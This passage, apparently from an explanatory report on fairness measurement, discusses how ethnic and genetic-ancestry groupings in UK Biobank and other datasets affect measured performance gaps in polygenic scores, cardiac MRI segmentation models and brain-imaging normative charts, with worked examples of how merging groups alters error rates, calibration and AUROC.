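They reduced the genetic data to 30,320 variants inherited largely independently of one another, then used a program called ADMIXTURE to estimate each participant's shares of ancestry from the four regions. They assigned anyone with at least 80% from one region to that region's group. Even with perfect estimates, this rule would normally exclude someone with three South Asian grandparents and one European grandparent, because their expected South Asian share is 75%.

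The cut-off placed 62,484 people and left out 15,812, or 20%. That percentage understates the losses for minority groups, because 50,685 of the people placed were in the European group. The method left out 57% of the 27,611 people it did not place in that group.

### Why the number of South Asians varies

Constantinescu and colleagues found only 2,782 South Asians in UK Biobank. Ohta, Tanigawa and colleagues (2024), in *A polygenic score method boosted by non-additive models*, found 7,952 by combining participants' own answers with principal components. St-Laurent and colleagues also used both. They trained a classifier to predict self-reported ethnicity from ten principal components and kept people whose predicted probability was above 99%. The groups still overlapped on a plot, so the researchers also removed people far from the centre of their group.

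The table compares the results with Fry and colleagues' counts of self-reported labels.

| Method | African | South Asian | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported labels | 8,066 (all Black groups) | 8,024 (Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi) | 1,574 (Chinese) |
| Admixture shares with an 80% cut-off (Constantinescu and colleagues) | 6,653 | 2,782 | 2,364 |
| Self-report and principal components (Ohta and colleagues) | 6,487 | 7,952 | 1,770 |
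| Classifier trained on self-report (St-Laurent and colleagues) | 7,704 | 7,128 | 1,738 |

The starting samples can't explain the low South Asian figure, because Ohta et al. and St-Laurent et al. removed close relatives before counting, which should have made their groups smaller. The 80% cut-off alone doesn't explain it either, since the same cut-off produced an African group of ordinary size and the largest East Asian group in the table.

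The most likely cause is the choice of reference population. Telugu speakers come mainly from south-eastern India, and people with roots in Pakistan or northern India tend to be genetically somewhat closer to Europeans. ADMIXTURE has to divide everyone's DNA among the four references, so it would assign part of a Punjabi participant's DNA to the British one. A European share just over 20% is enough to exclude that person, even if every known ancestor came from Punjab. Constantinescu and colleagues warn that one population is a poor proxy for a whole region, but they add that using more references would make it harder to assign each person to a single group.

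The other two methods avoid this problem because they use UK Biobank's own Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants as the reference for South Asian DNA. This makes them more dependent on self-report, so if participants' answers are ambiguous, some of that ambiguity carries over into the genetic groups.

Using the smaller group makes a fairness check less precise and could also change its result. If the explanation above is right, the 2,782 people are disproportionately from southern India and Sri Lanka, so the error rate for this "South Asian" group could differ from the rate among the 7,952 even with the same model and outcome.

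The East Asian column shows the opposite pattern. Constantinescu and colleagues placed 2,364 people in that group, at least 790 more than chose "Chinese". When they divided the group into three clusters, one corresponded to people born in the Philippines and another to people born in Japan. Genetic data can therefore identify some of the people UK Biobank's list puts under "any other Asian background" or "Other ethnic group".

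### When a genetic group is the right one

The case for using genetic groups is strongest in studies that search for variants linked to disease. Suppose a disease is more common in population A than in population B because of diet. If researchers pool the two, any variant more common in A will appear linked to the disease. Analysing people with similar DNA together reduces this risk, although Constantinescu and colleagues note that some bias can persist even within the white British set.

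Genetic groups can also help explain why a model fails. For example, the Duffy-null variant strongly affects counts of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, in people with African ancestry. It is rare in Europeans, so researchers who build a genetic prediction from European data often exclude it. The prediction then misses a major cause of low counts in people who carry the variant. Researchers can identify this problem more directly by comparing participants by genetic ancestry, or by the variant itself, than by comparing Black and White participants.

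Country of birth is not a good substitute for DNA in this kind of work. Constantinescu and colleagues found that many people in their South Asian group were born in East Africa.

The case for genetic labels is much weaker when the aim is to measure social disparities. Discrimination, language barriers and poverty do not depend on whether 80% of a person's DNA resembles a reference sample. Constantinescu and colleagues describe self-described ethnicity as a social and cultural construct that can help researchers account for environmental influences on disease. In the vitamin D study, the deprivation of the area where people lived was the only factor that helped to explain all three of the COVID-19 disparities examined. A genetic label would at best be an indirect indicator of such conditions.

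The choice matters most for people who don't fit a broad category and makes little difference for most of those who do. Sharma and colleagues found that the DNA of people who fit usually matches the label they chose. A strict genetic cut-off removes many people of mixed background, who may still face discrimination or receive worse care. It also tends to make each remaining group more uniform than a hospital's patients. A fairness check on the remaining people could miss errors concentrated among those removed.

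Neighbourhood data, like DNA, can substitute for a person's own answer. Honnorat and colleagues also analysed 1,057 people from the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis, an American heart study, and assigned each person to the largest ethnic group in their neighbourhood. A Chinese American in a mostly White area would count as White. Such a label may be a useful indicator of local living conditions, but the resulting "Asian" group consists of people who live in neighbourhoods where Asian people are the largest group.

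### Accuracy along a continuum of ancestry

Even a carefully defined genetic group has no natural boundary. In *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) examined what researchers miss when they calculate a single accuracy figure for polygenic scores in each group. These scores add up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's inherited tendency towards a trait, such as being tall or developing diabetes.

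They built scores for 84 traits from the data of 371,018 white British participants in UK Biobank. They then applied the scores to other UK Biobank participants and to 36,778 people in ATLAS, a biobank in Los Angeles. Instead of sorting people into groups, they calculated each person's genetic distance from the centre of the training data on 20 principal components:

- genetic distance = √( *c*₁² + *c*₂² + … + *c*₂₀² )

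Here *c*₁ is the person's position on the first component, measured from the centre, *c*₂ is their position on the second, and so on. With only two components and positions of 3 and 4, the distance would be 5.

They also estimated an accuracy for each individual:

- individual accuracy = 1 − (remaining uncertainty about the person's genetic tendency ÷ total genetic variance)

If the total variance is 1 and the remaining uncertainty is 0.3, the accuracy is 0.7. In ATLAS, the correlation between distance and accuracy averaged −0.95 across the 84 traits, so accuracy fell almost steadily as distance grew.

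The decline also occurred within groups. Among ATLAS participants of European ancestry, average accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the closest tenth. For height, the most distant tenth of Europeans had the same average accuracy, 0.71, as the closest tenth of Hispanic participants. A table with one figure per group would not show this overlap.

About 6% of ATLAS participants did not fit any genetic group, so a conventional analysis would have dropped them. The estimated accuracy of height predictions for these participants ranged from 0.21 to 0.63. Ding and colleagues argue that researchers should use genetic distance instead of discrete groups, partly because they could then include these people.

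Part of the very strong correlation is built into the method. Under the assumptions behind the accuracy formula, the uncertainty in a person's score depends mathematically on how far their DNA is from the training data. The formula also assumes that each variant has the same effect in everyone, so Ding and colleagues describe their estimates as upper bounds. When they divided ATLAS into 20 bands of genetic distance and compared the scores with people's measured heights, the correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.92. This is better evidence that average accuracy falls with distance, at least for height.

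*Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations* (2023) used data from South Africa, Uganda and the UK. It found that polygenic score accuracy differed as much between African populations as between continental groups outside Africa. A single "African" group, like the ones in the UK Biobank studies above, can therefore combine people for whom the same score differs greatly in accuracy.

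### Newer evidence from 2025 and 2026

Many researchers still report results by genetic group, and the averages differ widely. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (2025) covered 52 traits in UK Biobank and an American study of older adults. On average, polygenic scores had 51% as much predictive power in South Asians as in people of European ancestry, 37% as much in East Asians and 24% as much in people of African ancestry.

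The causes of the loss also differed between groups. Two genetic factors, how often each variant occurs and which variants people tend to inherit together, explained 82% of the loss in the African group but only 25% in the South Asian group and 34% in the East Asian group. Correcting only for those two factors would leave most of the loss in both Asian groups.

The loss also depends on the trait. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (2026) tested scores for five substance-use traits in *All of Us*. On average, scores based on European data kept only 3.8% of their predictive power in people of African ancestry. The East Asian average was 22.5%, but it covers only two of the traits because the researchers dropped East Asian participants from the other three, where there were too few of them.

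Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) made the most direct challenge to Ding and colleagues in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*. They built scores for 15 traits from 336,923 white British participants in UK Biobank and tested them on 69,500 others. They measured how far each prediction was from the person's actual height, weight or blood count, rather than estimating how uncertain the prediction should be.

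Genetic distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in individual errors for height. Deprivation explained between 0.02% and 0.53% of the variation for each of the 15 traits, and for most of them it explained more than genetic distance did. Errors generally grew with deprivation for 11 of the traits.

The two sets of results are compatible. When Wang and colleagues averaged over bands of 278 people, the accuracy of the height score also fell with distance. But a person's height depends on nutrition, illness and many variants that the score leaves out, so two people at the same distance can have very different errors. Distance therefore predicts the average accuracy in a group much better than it predicts whether the score will be wrong for a particular patient.

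Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy does not always decline steadily with genetic distance from the training group. For white blood cell count, the score had almost no predictive value even for people fairly close to that group. For weight, accuracy was highest at intermediate distances. Replacing groups with genetic distance therefore does not provide a general rule for where a score will fail.

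The choice of measure can reverse the pattern. For type 2 diabetes, Wang and colleagues flagged anyone whose score would have been in the top quarter of the training group. Among people far from the training group, the share of true cases that were flagged rose with distance, so the false negative rate fell. The share of flagged people who had diabetes stayed roughly constant.

One possible reason is that scores shift with ancestry, as Ding and colleagues found for 82 of their 84 traits, so a fixed cut-off flags more people in some populations than in others. A researcher who checked only the false negative rate would conclude that the diabetes score worked better for people genetically distant from those whose data were used to build it.

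## What merging groups does to a measured gap

Merging detailed groups tends to shrink the largest measured gap between groups. For error rates and other averages, this follows from arithmetic, whatever the model or the data. For some other common measures, including AUROC, merging can create a gap where the detailed groups had none.

### Measures that average over people

Accuracy, the false negative rate and the false positive rate are all averages. Each person who counts towards the measure contributes a 1 or a 0, and the rate is the mean of those values. The value for a merged group is therefore a weighted mean of the values for the detailed groups. Write *n*(*g*) for the number of people in group *g* who count towards the measure, and *N* for the total across the groups that are merged:

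- merged value = (*n*(1) ÷ *N*) × *M*(1) + (*n*(2) ÷ *N*) × *M*(2) + …

Different measures count different people, so the weights differ too:

| Measure | People who set the weights |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Everyone |
| False negative rate | People with the outcome |
| False positive rate | People without the outcome |
| Share of flagged people who have the outcome | People whom the model flags |

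When two groups of equal size are merged, they can still carry unequal weight in the combined error rate. In an invented example, researchers test a diabetes model on 1,000 Pakistani and 1,000 Chinese patients and report the results under a single "Asian" category. The disease develops in 200 of the Pakistani patients and 50 of the Chinese patients, so Pakistani patients make up 80% of those who develop diabetes but only 46% of those who don't. If the model misses 10% of the Pakistani cases and 30% of the Chinese cases, the merged false negative rate is 14%, much closer to the Pakistani rate. If it wrongly flags 12% of the healthy Pakistani patients and 4% of the healthy Chinese patients, the merged false positive rate is 7.7%, slightly closer to the Chinese rate.

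A merged group's error rate is a weighted mean of the rates of the detailed groups in it, so it lies between the lowest and highest of those rates. Merging therefore can't produce a group with a lower error rate than the best detailed group or a higher one than the worst. As a result, the largest gap between groups and the ratio of the worst error rate to the best can shrink or stay the same, but they can't grow.

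Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, proved the version for ratios. They were interested in people who belong to several categories at once, such as Black women, and in what happens when researchers stop separating them by race and compare only women with men. Their worked example uses invented university admissions:

| | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
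|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 admitted (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 315 of 357 (88.2%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 247 of 343 (72.0%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | |

With all four groups separate, the highest rejection rate is 4.5 times the lowest. Merging across gender reduces the ratio to 2.4, and merging across race reduces it to 1.3. Merging across race also reverses the gender gap. Applicants of gender A are admitted at a higher rate within each race but at a lower rate overall, because most of them belong to the race with the lower admission rate. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Merging can therefore reverse a gap, although the merged gap can't exceed the largest gap between the separate groups.

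A model that performs equally well for every detailed group also performs equally well for the broad ones, but *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) notes that the converse does not hold. In the earlier example of diabetes patients in Chicago, merging Indian and Chinese patients cut the largest gap from 20 percentage points to 1.7. The gap would have fallen to zero if the model had also missed 16.7% of cases among White patients. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) applies the same reasoning to a different definition of fairness, with a proof that also depends on the best and worst merged groups lying within the range of the detailed ones.

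The guarantee that merging groups cannot increase the gap applies only to the largest gap. The gap reported for a particular person's group can still grow. For example, if researchers combine an Indian group that has a small gap with a group that has a large one, the gap reported for an Indian patient grows. The guarantee also does not help compare two groupings when neither is a merger of the other. Putting Chinese participants under "Asian" may produce a larger or smaller gap than putting them under "Other".

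### Where the variation goes

Merging doesn't remove the differences between detailed groups. It moves them inside the merged group, where a comparison of averages can't detect them. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, makes this exact, because the total variance across people splits into two parts:

- total variance = average variance within groups + variance between group averages

In both parts, each group counts in proportion to its size. The total is the same however researchers divide people up, so any reduction in the second part is matched by an equal increase in the first.

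If two groups have shares *w*₁ and *w*₂ and averages *M*(1) and *M*(2), the variance between them is *w*₁ × *w*₂ × (*M*(1) − *M*(2))². Suppose two groups of equal size have average scores of 90 and 80, and each has a standard deviation of 3. The variance within groups is 9 and the variance between them is 0.5 × 0.5 × 100, or 25. The merged group's variance is the sum, 34, which gives a standard deviation of 5.8, almost twice that of either group. An unusually wide spread within a broad group can therefore indicate that it combines people for whom the model works differently, though a few extreme cases can have the same effect.

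### Calibration and AUROC

Calibration is more complicated because researchers often ignore the direction of the error. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of diabetes for each of 100 Indian patients and 100 Chinese patients, and 30 of the Indian patients and 10 of the Chinese patients develop it. The model is wrong by 10 percentage points for each group, but its prediction is exactly right for the merged group, where 40 of the 200 patients develop diabetes.

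If the model is also wrong by 10 points for White patients, the three detailed groups have calibration errors of the same size and the gap between them is zero. Merging the two Asian groups cancels their errors, so the error is zero for Asian patients but still 10 points for White patients, and the gap becomes 10 points. A researcher might conclude that the model worked perfectly for Asian patients and badly for White ones. If the errors kept their plus and minus signs, the merged error would be an average of the detailed groups' errors, but it would still be zero for Asian patients.

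AUROC is an average over pairs of people. Merging two groups adds pairs whose members come from different groups. The separate AUROCs do not measure how the model ranks those pairs, so the merged AUROC cannot be calculated from them alone.

Suppose an Indian patient who develops diabetes has a score of 0.9 and one who doesn't has a score of 0.8. The corresponding scores for two Chinese patients are 0.3 and 0.2. The model ranks both groups perfectly, so each has an AUROC of 1. The merged group has four pairs:

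| Patient with diabetes | Patient without diabetes | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|
| Indian, 0.9 | Indian, 0.8 | Yes |
| Indian, 0.9 | Chinese, 0.2 | Yes |
| Chinese, 0.3 | Chinese, 0.2 | Yes |
| Chinese, 0.3 | Indian, 0.8 | No |

The merged AUROC is 0.75. If the AUROC for White patients were also 1, merging would widen the largest gap from zero to 0.25.

The merged AUROC can also overstate how well a model ranks people within each group. Suppose a model gives every member of one group a score of 0.8 and every member of another a score of 0.2. It can't rank people within either group, so the AUROC in each is 0.5. If 9 of the 10 people in the high-scoring group have the outcome and only 1 of the 10 in the low-scoring group does, the merged AUROC is 0.90, even though the scores only distinguish one group from the other.

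Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, gave a general formula that weights each type of pair by the share of people with the outcome who come from one group, multiplied by the share of people without it who come from the other. They also showed that cross-group pairs can matter in practice, using a score trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants to rank those who did not reoffend above those who committed a violent offence. The score's AUROC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among White defendants, which suggests a small advantage for Black defendants. But a Black defendant who did not reoffend ranked above a violent White reoffender in only 60.4% of pairs, while a White defendant who did not reoffend ranked above a violent Black reoffender in 81.3%. Separate AUROCs for detailed groups miss this kind of problem, so a merged AUROC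 can add information, although it can't replace the detailed ones.

### A heart-scan model and six groups

Research on heart scans from UK Biobank provides real numbers that can be regrouped. Doctors use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to measure how much blood the heart holds and pumps, which requires outlining its chambers on each image. Software increasingly does this task, called segmentation.

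Researchers usually grade the software with the Dice score, which measures how far its outline overlaps with an expert's. If *A* is the area the expert marked and *B* is the area the software marked:

- Dice score = 2 × (area in both *A* and *B*) ÷ (area of *A* + area of *B*)

The score is twice the number of pixels marked by both the expert and the software, divided by the sum of the pixels each marked. If the expert marks 100 pixels, the software marks 120 and 99 are in both, the score is 198 ÷ 220, or 90%. A perfect match scores 100% and no overlap scores zero. Each participant has their own score, so a merged group's average is the mean of the original groups' averages weighted by their number of participants, as with an error rate.

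*Fairness in Cardiac MR Image Analysis* (Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues, 2021) tested a segmentation program called nnU-Net on heart scans from 5,903 UK Biobank participants, about 80% of them White. The program outlined the blood in the left ventricle, the muscle around it and the blood in the right ventricle. Its average Dice score was 93.51% for White participants and about 84% to 89% for the other groups, while men and women had nearly identical scores.

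Two problems make the paper's figures hard to regroup. The Chinese average is 83.82% in one table and 87.63% in another, for what appears to be the same model. The average for the whole test set, 87.05%, is the plain average of the six group scores, so the small Chinese group counts as much as the White one. If four-fifths of participants scored 93.51% on average, an average over all participants would be at least 91.5%, even if everyone else scored as badly as the lowest group.

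The team's 2022 follow-up includes the numbers needed for regrouping. It covered 5,660 participants who had no known heart disease but could have risk factors such as diabetes. Experts who did not know the participants' race had traced the outlines by hand. The team trained and tuned the program on 4,410 participants, 81% of them White, and tested it on the other 1,250.

| Group | People in test set | Average Dice score | Gap from White |
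|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,025 | 92.39% | – |
| Asian | 83 | 88.29% | 4.10 points |
| Black | 47 | 86.02% | 6.37 points |
| Other | 34 | 85.96% | 6.43 points |
| Mixed | 34 | 84.49% | 7.90 points |
| Chinese | 27 | 83.77% | 8.62 points |

The paper's abstract puts the scores for minority groups at 86–89%, which does not match these results. The calculations below use the table.

### Regrouping the results

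If researchers followed the current British census and merged Chinese participants into the Asian category, the new Asian group would have 110 members:

- merged score = (83 × 88.29 + 27 × 83.77) ÷ 110 = 87.18%

The merged group's gap from White participants would be 5.21 points. That is larger than the gap for the original Asian group but much smaller than the 8.62 points for Chinese participants, who would no longer have a separate figure.

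The measured gap also depends on who is in the test set. Chinese participants make up 25% of this merged group, compared with 14% of the same group in UK Biobank as a whole and about 8% of the Asian category in the census for England and Wales. If each group's average score stayed the same, the gap would be 4.72 points with UK Biobank's proportions and 4.46 with the census's. Another research team could therefore report a smaller gap for "Asian" participants even if the model had not improved.

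Merging two groups turns the difference between them into variation within the merged group. For example, scores for the heart muscle averaged 86.46% for Asian participants and 79.75% for Chinese participants, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points in each group. If the two groups were merged, the standard deviation would be 3.6 points, and about 64% of the variance would come from the difference between the original groups.

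Other regroupings from the previous section change the results in different ways. For several of them, the table gives the standard deviation of the 2022 scores across groups, in both of its usual forms.

| Groups compared | Largest gap | Worst-to-best error ratio | Standard deviation (÷ *K* − 1) | Standard deviation (÷ *K*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 8.62 | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.87 |
| Chinese merged into Asian, others unchanged | 7.90 | 2.04 | 3.05 | 2.73 |
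| Chinese merged into Other, others unchanged | 7.90 | 2.04 | 3.23 | 2.89 |
| White, Black and merged Asian only | 6.37 | 1.84 | 3.39 | 2.77 |
| White and everyone else | 6.04 | 1.79 | 4.27 | 3.02 |

In the error ratio, error is 100% minus the Dice score. With all six groups, for example, the ratio is 16.23 ÷ 7.61, or 2.13.

The largest gap and the ratio both fall as the groups become broader. White participants always have the best score. Chinese participants have the worst score when they are a separate group. When they are no longer a separate group, Mixed participants have the worst score, and if researchers also drop the Mixed and Other groups, Black participants do.

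The standard deviation behaves differently because every group counts equally, whatever its size. White participants are one group out of six in the first row and one out of three in the fourth. The five minority scores are fairly close together, so the average is near them and the standard deviation stays low. With fewer minority groups, the White score has more influence. Dividing by *K* − 1 strengthens this effect. Between the first and fourth rows, the sum of squared differences from the average falls by about half, from 49.3 to 23.0, but the divisor falls by more, from 5 to 2.

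A researcher who replaced the six groups with White, Black and Asian could therefore report a lower or higher disparity for the same model, depending on the measure. The largest gap falls by a quarter, but the standard deviation that Puyol-Antón and colleagues used in 2021 rises by 8%. If the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by *K* instead, it falls by 3%.

Some recent studies use the coarsest comparison in the table. *A versatile foundation model for cine cardiac magnetic resonance image analysis tasks* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes CineMA, a general-purpose heart-scan model trained on 74,916 UK Biobank scans. The paper reports consistent performance across demographic groups, but its ethnicity check compared only White with non-White participants. The model may well perform equally well for the detailed groups, but this check can't establish that, because good results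 for one minority group could offset poor results for another.

### How far to trust the gaps

The detailed results are based on very few people, with only 27 in the Chinese average. The follow-up's 95% confidence intervals were roughly 81–86% for Chinese participants and 88–90% for Asian participants. The intervals do not overlap, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference, but the exact gap of 8.62 points is uncertain.

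The problem is much worse in the follow-up's test on 150 people with diseased heart muscle. The team used the software's outlines to sort them into heart failure categories by ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. In the category with a normal ejection fraction, the misclassification rate was 7.48% for White participants and 23.26% for all minority participants combined. The rate for Chinese participants was 50%, but that was two out of four people. The merged figure is more useful here because it is based on 43 people, even though merging reduced the largest gap from 42.5 to 15.8 percentage points.

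The Dice score itself could also create a gap. An error of a given width covers a larger share of a small organ than of a large one, so it lowers the score more. Häntze, Buser and colleagues (2025), in *Sex-based Bias Inherent in the Dice Similarity Coefficient*, measured this effect by shifting the outlines of organs in 25 men and 25 women by 1 mm. On the score's scale of 0 to 1, women's scores were about 0.03 lower on average for organs smaller than 100 cubic centimetres. The difference was close to zero for the whole heart.

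The software in the heart study outlined separate parts of the heart, which are much smaller than the whole, so Häntze and colleagues' result for the whole heart is not fully reassuring. Chinese participants did have smaller hearts, and relative to body size, their left ventricles held about 20% less blood when full than those of White participants. But the software's average error in measuring that volume was also larger in absolute terms for Chinese participants, at 4.4 units compared with 2.3, which the Dice score's sensitivity to size can't explain. Heart size also can't explain the low scores of Black participants, whose left ventricles were slightly larger than those of White participants. The differences between groups remained after the team adjusted for heart volumes, age, sex, weight, blood pressure and several other factors.

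### Training data and the search for a cause

The simplest explanation is that the software was trained on too few scans from minority groups. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A systematic study of race and sex bias* by training the software on sets of 176 people with different mixes of White and Black, or White and Asian, participants. Each test set had 84 people, half from each group. The table shows the median Dice scores.

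| Minority share of training set | Black | White | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.924 | 0.953 | 0.912 | 0.944 |
| 25% | 0.956 | 0.954 | 0.955 | 0.944 |
| 50% | 0.964 | 0.952 | 0.972 | 0.944 |
| 100% | 0.970 | 0.928 | 0.974 | 0.913 |

Raising the minority share of the training set from nothing to a quarter closed the gap with White participants without lowering White participants' scores. But when the training set was split equally between White participants and either Black or Asian participants, the White participants scored lower. Lee and colleagues suggest that White participants' hearts may vary more, which would make them harder to outline.

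The errors for heart volume and ejection fraction showed no clear pattern, even where the Dice scores differed. Each error was the predicted value minus the true value, so overestimates and underestimates could cancel within a group, as in the calibration example. But the spread of the errors was also similar across training sets, so cancellation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A gap in Dice scores does not necessarily mean an equally large gap in the measurements doctors use.

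Too little training data can cause a gap only if the groups' scans differ. To find out how they differ, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues trained a separate program to tell whether a scan came from a Black or a White participant (*An investigation into the causes of race bias*, 2025). They used 218 people from each group, matched by age and sex. The program was right 95.9% of the time with complete images and 74.2% with only the experts' outlines of the heart. Its accuracy fell to 55.4%, little better than guessing, when they cropped the images tightly around the heart. When they kept the surroundings and blurred the heart, it was 91.3%.

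Most of the visible difference was therefore outside the heart. Maps of which image areas influenced the program pointed to a similar conclusion. The strongest influence came from imaging artefacts in 50% of test images, from parts of the body other than the heart, such as the fat under the skin, in 42%, and from the heart in only 6%.

This does not prove that fat or artefacts cause the segmentation gap. Training the segmentation program on cropped images reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. The gap also persisted among people matched on body mass index, although matching reduced the other program's ability to identify race almost to chance. The segmentation gap and the ability to identify race from a scan may therefore have partly different causes.

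If body composition contributes, a merged Asian group would be poorly suited to studying it. In a later test set from the same research group, body mass index averaged 25.9 among Asian participants and 24.0 among Chinese participants. The averages were 26.9 for White participants and 28.8 for Black participants.

### Attempts to close the gap

Lee and others then tried to use the finding about cropping to make the software fairer. In *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues, 2025), they deliberately created an extreme imbalance, with 4,221 White and 15 Black participants in the training set. They compared an uncorrected model with three standard remedies:

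- Oversampling shows the program the few Black participants' scans repeatedly, so that each batch of training data has equal numbers from both groups.
- Reweighing makes errors on Black participants' scans count for more during training.
- Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, concentrates training on whichever group currently has the worst results.

They also tried a two-stage method, in which one program finds the heart in the full image and a second outlines it in a cropped version. This method would work in a hospital, where no expert outline exists to guide the cropping. The test set included 469 White and 223 Black participants.

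| Images and remedy | White median Dice | Black median Dice | Gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, none | 0.896 | 0.846 | 0.050 | 1.49 |
| Full, oversampling | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| Full, reweighing | 0.891 | 0.831 | 0.059 | 1.54 |
| Full, Group DRO | 0.893 | 0.865 | 0.028 | 1.26 |
| Two-stage cropping, none | 0.959 | 0.937 | 0.021 | 1.52 |
| Two-stage cropping, oversampling | 0.958 | 0.941 | 0.016 | 1.38 |
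| Two-stage cropping, reweighing | 0.951 | 0.935 | 0.016 | 1.33 |
| Two-stage cropping, Group DRO | 0.955 | 0.943 | 0.012 | 1.28 |

Oversampling on full images almost closed the gap. It also improved results for the Mixed, Asian, Chinese and Other groups, none of which were in the training set. Two-stage cropping instead raised the scores of both groups much more than any remedy did on full images.

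Cropping alone made the software fairer by one measure and slightly less fair by another. The gap in errors between Black and White participants fell from 0.050 to 0.021, but the ratio rose from 1.49 to 1.52 because White participants' errors shrank by a larger proportion. Black patients would still be better off with the cropped version, which made far fewer errors for them.

These scores are medians, so the weighted-mean formula doesn't apply to them. A merged group's median must still lie between the highest and lowest medians of the groups it combines, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate it. Finding the median for Asian and Chinese participants together would require each person's score.

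The team also tested the software on only 30 White and 54 Black patients with suspected high blood pressure at St Thomas' Hospital in London. This test defined the groups more narrowly than UK Biobank does. It counted patients as Black or White only if both parents identified as having African or European descent, respectively, so it excluded patients with one parent from each group.

On these patients, the uncorrected model had a gap of 0.007, and oversampling raised it to 0.012. Two-stage cropping with oversampling had a gap of 0.008, no better than the uncorrected model, but it raised the median from 0.886 to 0.928 for White patients and from 0.879 to 0.920 for Black patients. The outside test therefore supports cropping as a way to improve accuracy for both groups, but it provides little evidence about closing a gap because the uncorrected model's gap was already very small.

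The King's College London press summary *Study shows how to mitigate racial bias in AI* (2026) reports that no approach had a statistically significant racial bias on the outside data. The paper marks one exception, a gap of 0.012 for oversampling with images cropped using the experts' outlines. With 84 patients, the lack of a significant result is also weak evidence that there is no gap.

The best method for Black participants worked less well for Asian participants. In a supplementary experiment, Lee and colleagues trained the software on White and Asian participants instead. Oversampling on full images again removed the gap, with medians of 0.904 for Asian and 0.899 for White participants. Two-stage cropping alone left a gap of 0.022, but adding oversampling widened it to 0.063, as the Asian median fell from 0.936 to 0.895. The same combination had narrowed the gap for Black participants,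 so an average over a merged "non-White" group could have concealed the harm to Asian participants.

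## When "Asian" means different people in two brain-imaging datasets

Two datasets can use the same label for different people. *To which reference class do you belong?* (Rutherford, Wolfers and colleagues, 2024) measured racial gaps in brain charts using UK Biobank and the Human Connectome Project. The "Asian" group in UK Biobank was probably mainly South Asian, but the make-up of the one in the Connectome Project is unknown. The charts behaved differently for the two groups, but this may not be because the groups included different people.

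### Brain charts and deviation scores

A normative model is a statistical chart of the expected range of a body measurement, given a person's age and sex. Paediatricians use the same idea when they plot a child's height on a growth chart. Rutherford and colleagues charted the thickness of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, in 148 regions. For each region, the model predicts a person's thickness and estimates how far people normally differ from the prediction. The deviation score, *Z*, expresses the person's difference in units of that normal variation:

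- *Z* = (*y* − *ŷ*) ÷ √(*σ*² + *s*²)

Here *y* is the measured thickness, *ŷ* is the predicted thickness, *σ*² is the variance between people that the model can't explain, and *s*² is the extra variance from uncertainty in the model itself. Suppose a region is 2.4 mm thick, the prediction is 2.6 mm, and the two variances are 0.0081 and 0.0019. The denominator is √0.01, or 0.1, so *Z* is −2. (The researchers first transformed the measurements to fit a bell curve, a step that this example leaves out.)

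If a chart fits a group well, the group's average score is close to zero. If the average shifts even slightly, to −0.3, the share of members scoring below −2 rises from 2.3% to 4.5%. A doctor who treated scores below −2 as a warning sign would then flag healthy people in that group almost twice as often as in a group the chart fits well.

Rutherford and colleagues compared three versions of the chart:

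| Version | Information used | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | Age, sex and scanning site | About 58,000 people of unknown race |
| Race left out | Age and sex | UK Biobank and Connectome Project participants |
| Race included | Age, sex and race | The same participants as for "race left out" |

In the third version, the model adjusts its prediction by a fixed amount for everyone in a racial group, whatever their age or sex. The second and third versions also have the same test participants, so only the race adjustment differs between them. The researchers tested the pre-trained version on a different sample.

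### Who counted as Asian

In UK Biobank, Rutherford and colleagues merged Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese participants into one Asian group, together with people whose only recorded answer was "Asian or Asian British". In the Connectome Project, they kept the existing category, which combines Asians, Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. They excluded people whose background was mixed, unknown or Native American.

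The paper's list of merged answers omits "any other Asian background", which about a fifth of the people in UK Biobank's Asian category chose. The paper does not state what happened to them.

The UK Biobank brain scans that Honnorat and colleagues analysed give a rough idea of the mix. Of the 448 people from the four named groups, 60% were Indian, 25% Chinese, 13% Pakistani and 1% Bangladeshi. The Connectome Project has no such breakdown, so its labels don't show how many of its Asian participants were East Asian.

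The Connectome group is also much smaller. In *Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity*, Li, Bzdok and colleagues (2022) had usable data from 948 of the project's participants, of whom 721 were white, 129 were African American and 59 were Asian or Pacific Islander.

### The measured gaps

Rutherford and colleagues compared White participants with each minority group in every brain region. The table shows the percentage of regions where the difference was statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests. "Error" is the measured thickness minus the predicted thickness.

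| Dataset and comparison | Measure | Pre-trained | Race left out | Race included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectome Project, White and Asian | Deviation | 40% | 49% | 9% |
| | Error | 74% | 64% | 55% |
| Connectome Project, White and Black | Deviation | 55% | 51% | 5% |
| | Error | 56% | 28% | 54% |
| UK Biobank, White and Asian | Deviation | 17% | 25% | 19% |
| | Error | 71% | 56% | 53% |
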